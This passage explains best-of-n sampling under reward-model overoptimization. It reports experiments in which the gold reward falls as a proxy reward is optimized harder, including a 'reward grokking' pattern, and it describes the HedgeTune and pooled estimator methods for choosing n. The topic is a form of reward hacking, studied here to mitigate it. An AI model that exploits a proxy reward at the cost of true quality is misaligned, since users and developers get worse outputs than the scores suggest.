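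The gold model in the second experiment, AlpacaRM, was trained on human preferences. The researchers trained proxies with 44 million parameters on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons, with either no label noise or 25% noise, and repeated each run with four random seeds. They then scored 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts. Gold reward declined more with noisy labels and with less training data. The effect of less data agrees with the 2022 finding.

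Other runs didn't fit the 2022 formula with positive coefficients. In some, the gold reward fell from the start, so the best choice was n = 1. Even with two samples, the one with the higher proxy score was worse on average, which is surprising for a model trained on thousands of such pairs. Khalaf and colleagues suggest that with a large training set, errors may show up at small n, but that doesn't explain why the proxy would do worse than chance. In other runs, the gold reward fell or stayed flat over small and medium n and then rose at large n. They call this pattern "reward grokking" and leave its cause to future work.

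### Choosing n from gold scores

Khalaf and colleagues propose an algorithm called HedgeTune for choosing n in practice. It takes a set of outputs with both proxy and gold scores, converts the proxy scores to ranks, and searches numerically for the n that satisfies the threshold condition. The developer needs gold scores only once, for calibration. They could come from a stronger reward model or a language model judge, even if either would be too expensive to run on every request.

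For ordinary best-of-n, the pooled estimator can do the same job with the same scores. It estimates the gold reward at every n up to the pool size, so the developer can pick the highest point even if the curve turns more than once. HedgeTune searches for a point where the slope is zero, which in the "reward grokking" runs could be the lowest point of the curve. HedgeTune is more useful for soft best-of-n, where the developer has to set a temperature as well as n.

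Picking the highest point introduces a small winner's curse, because the measured peak is partly luck. Aouad and colleagues chose n and measured the peak reward on the same 128 prompts, so their peaks are probably slightly too high. A developer can avoid this by choosing n on one set of prompts and measuring the gold reward on another. If the curve is as flat near its peak as in the worked example, the smallest n with a reward close to the maximum is a better choice than the n at the peak, because it takes less compute and leaves more room for error if the proxy is worse than the calibration suggested.
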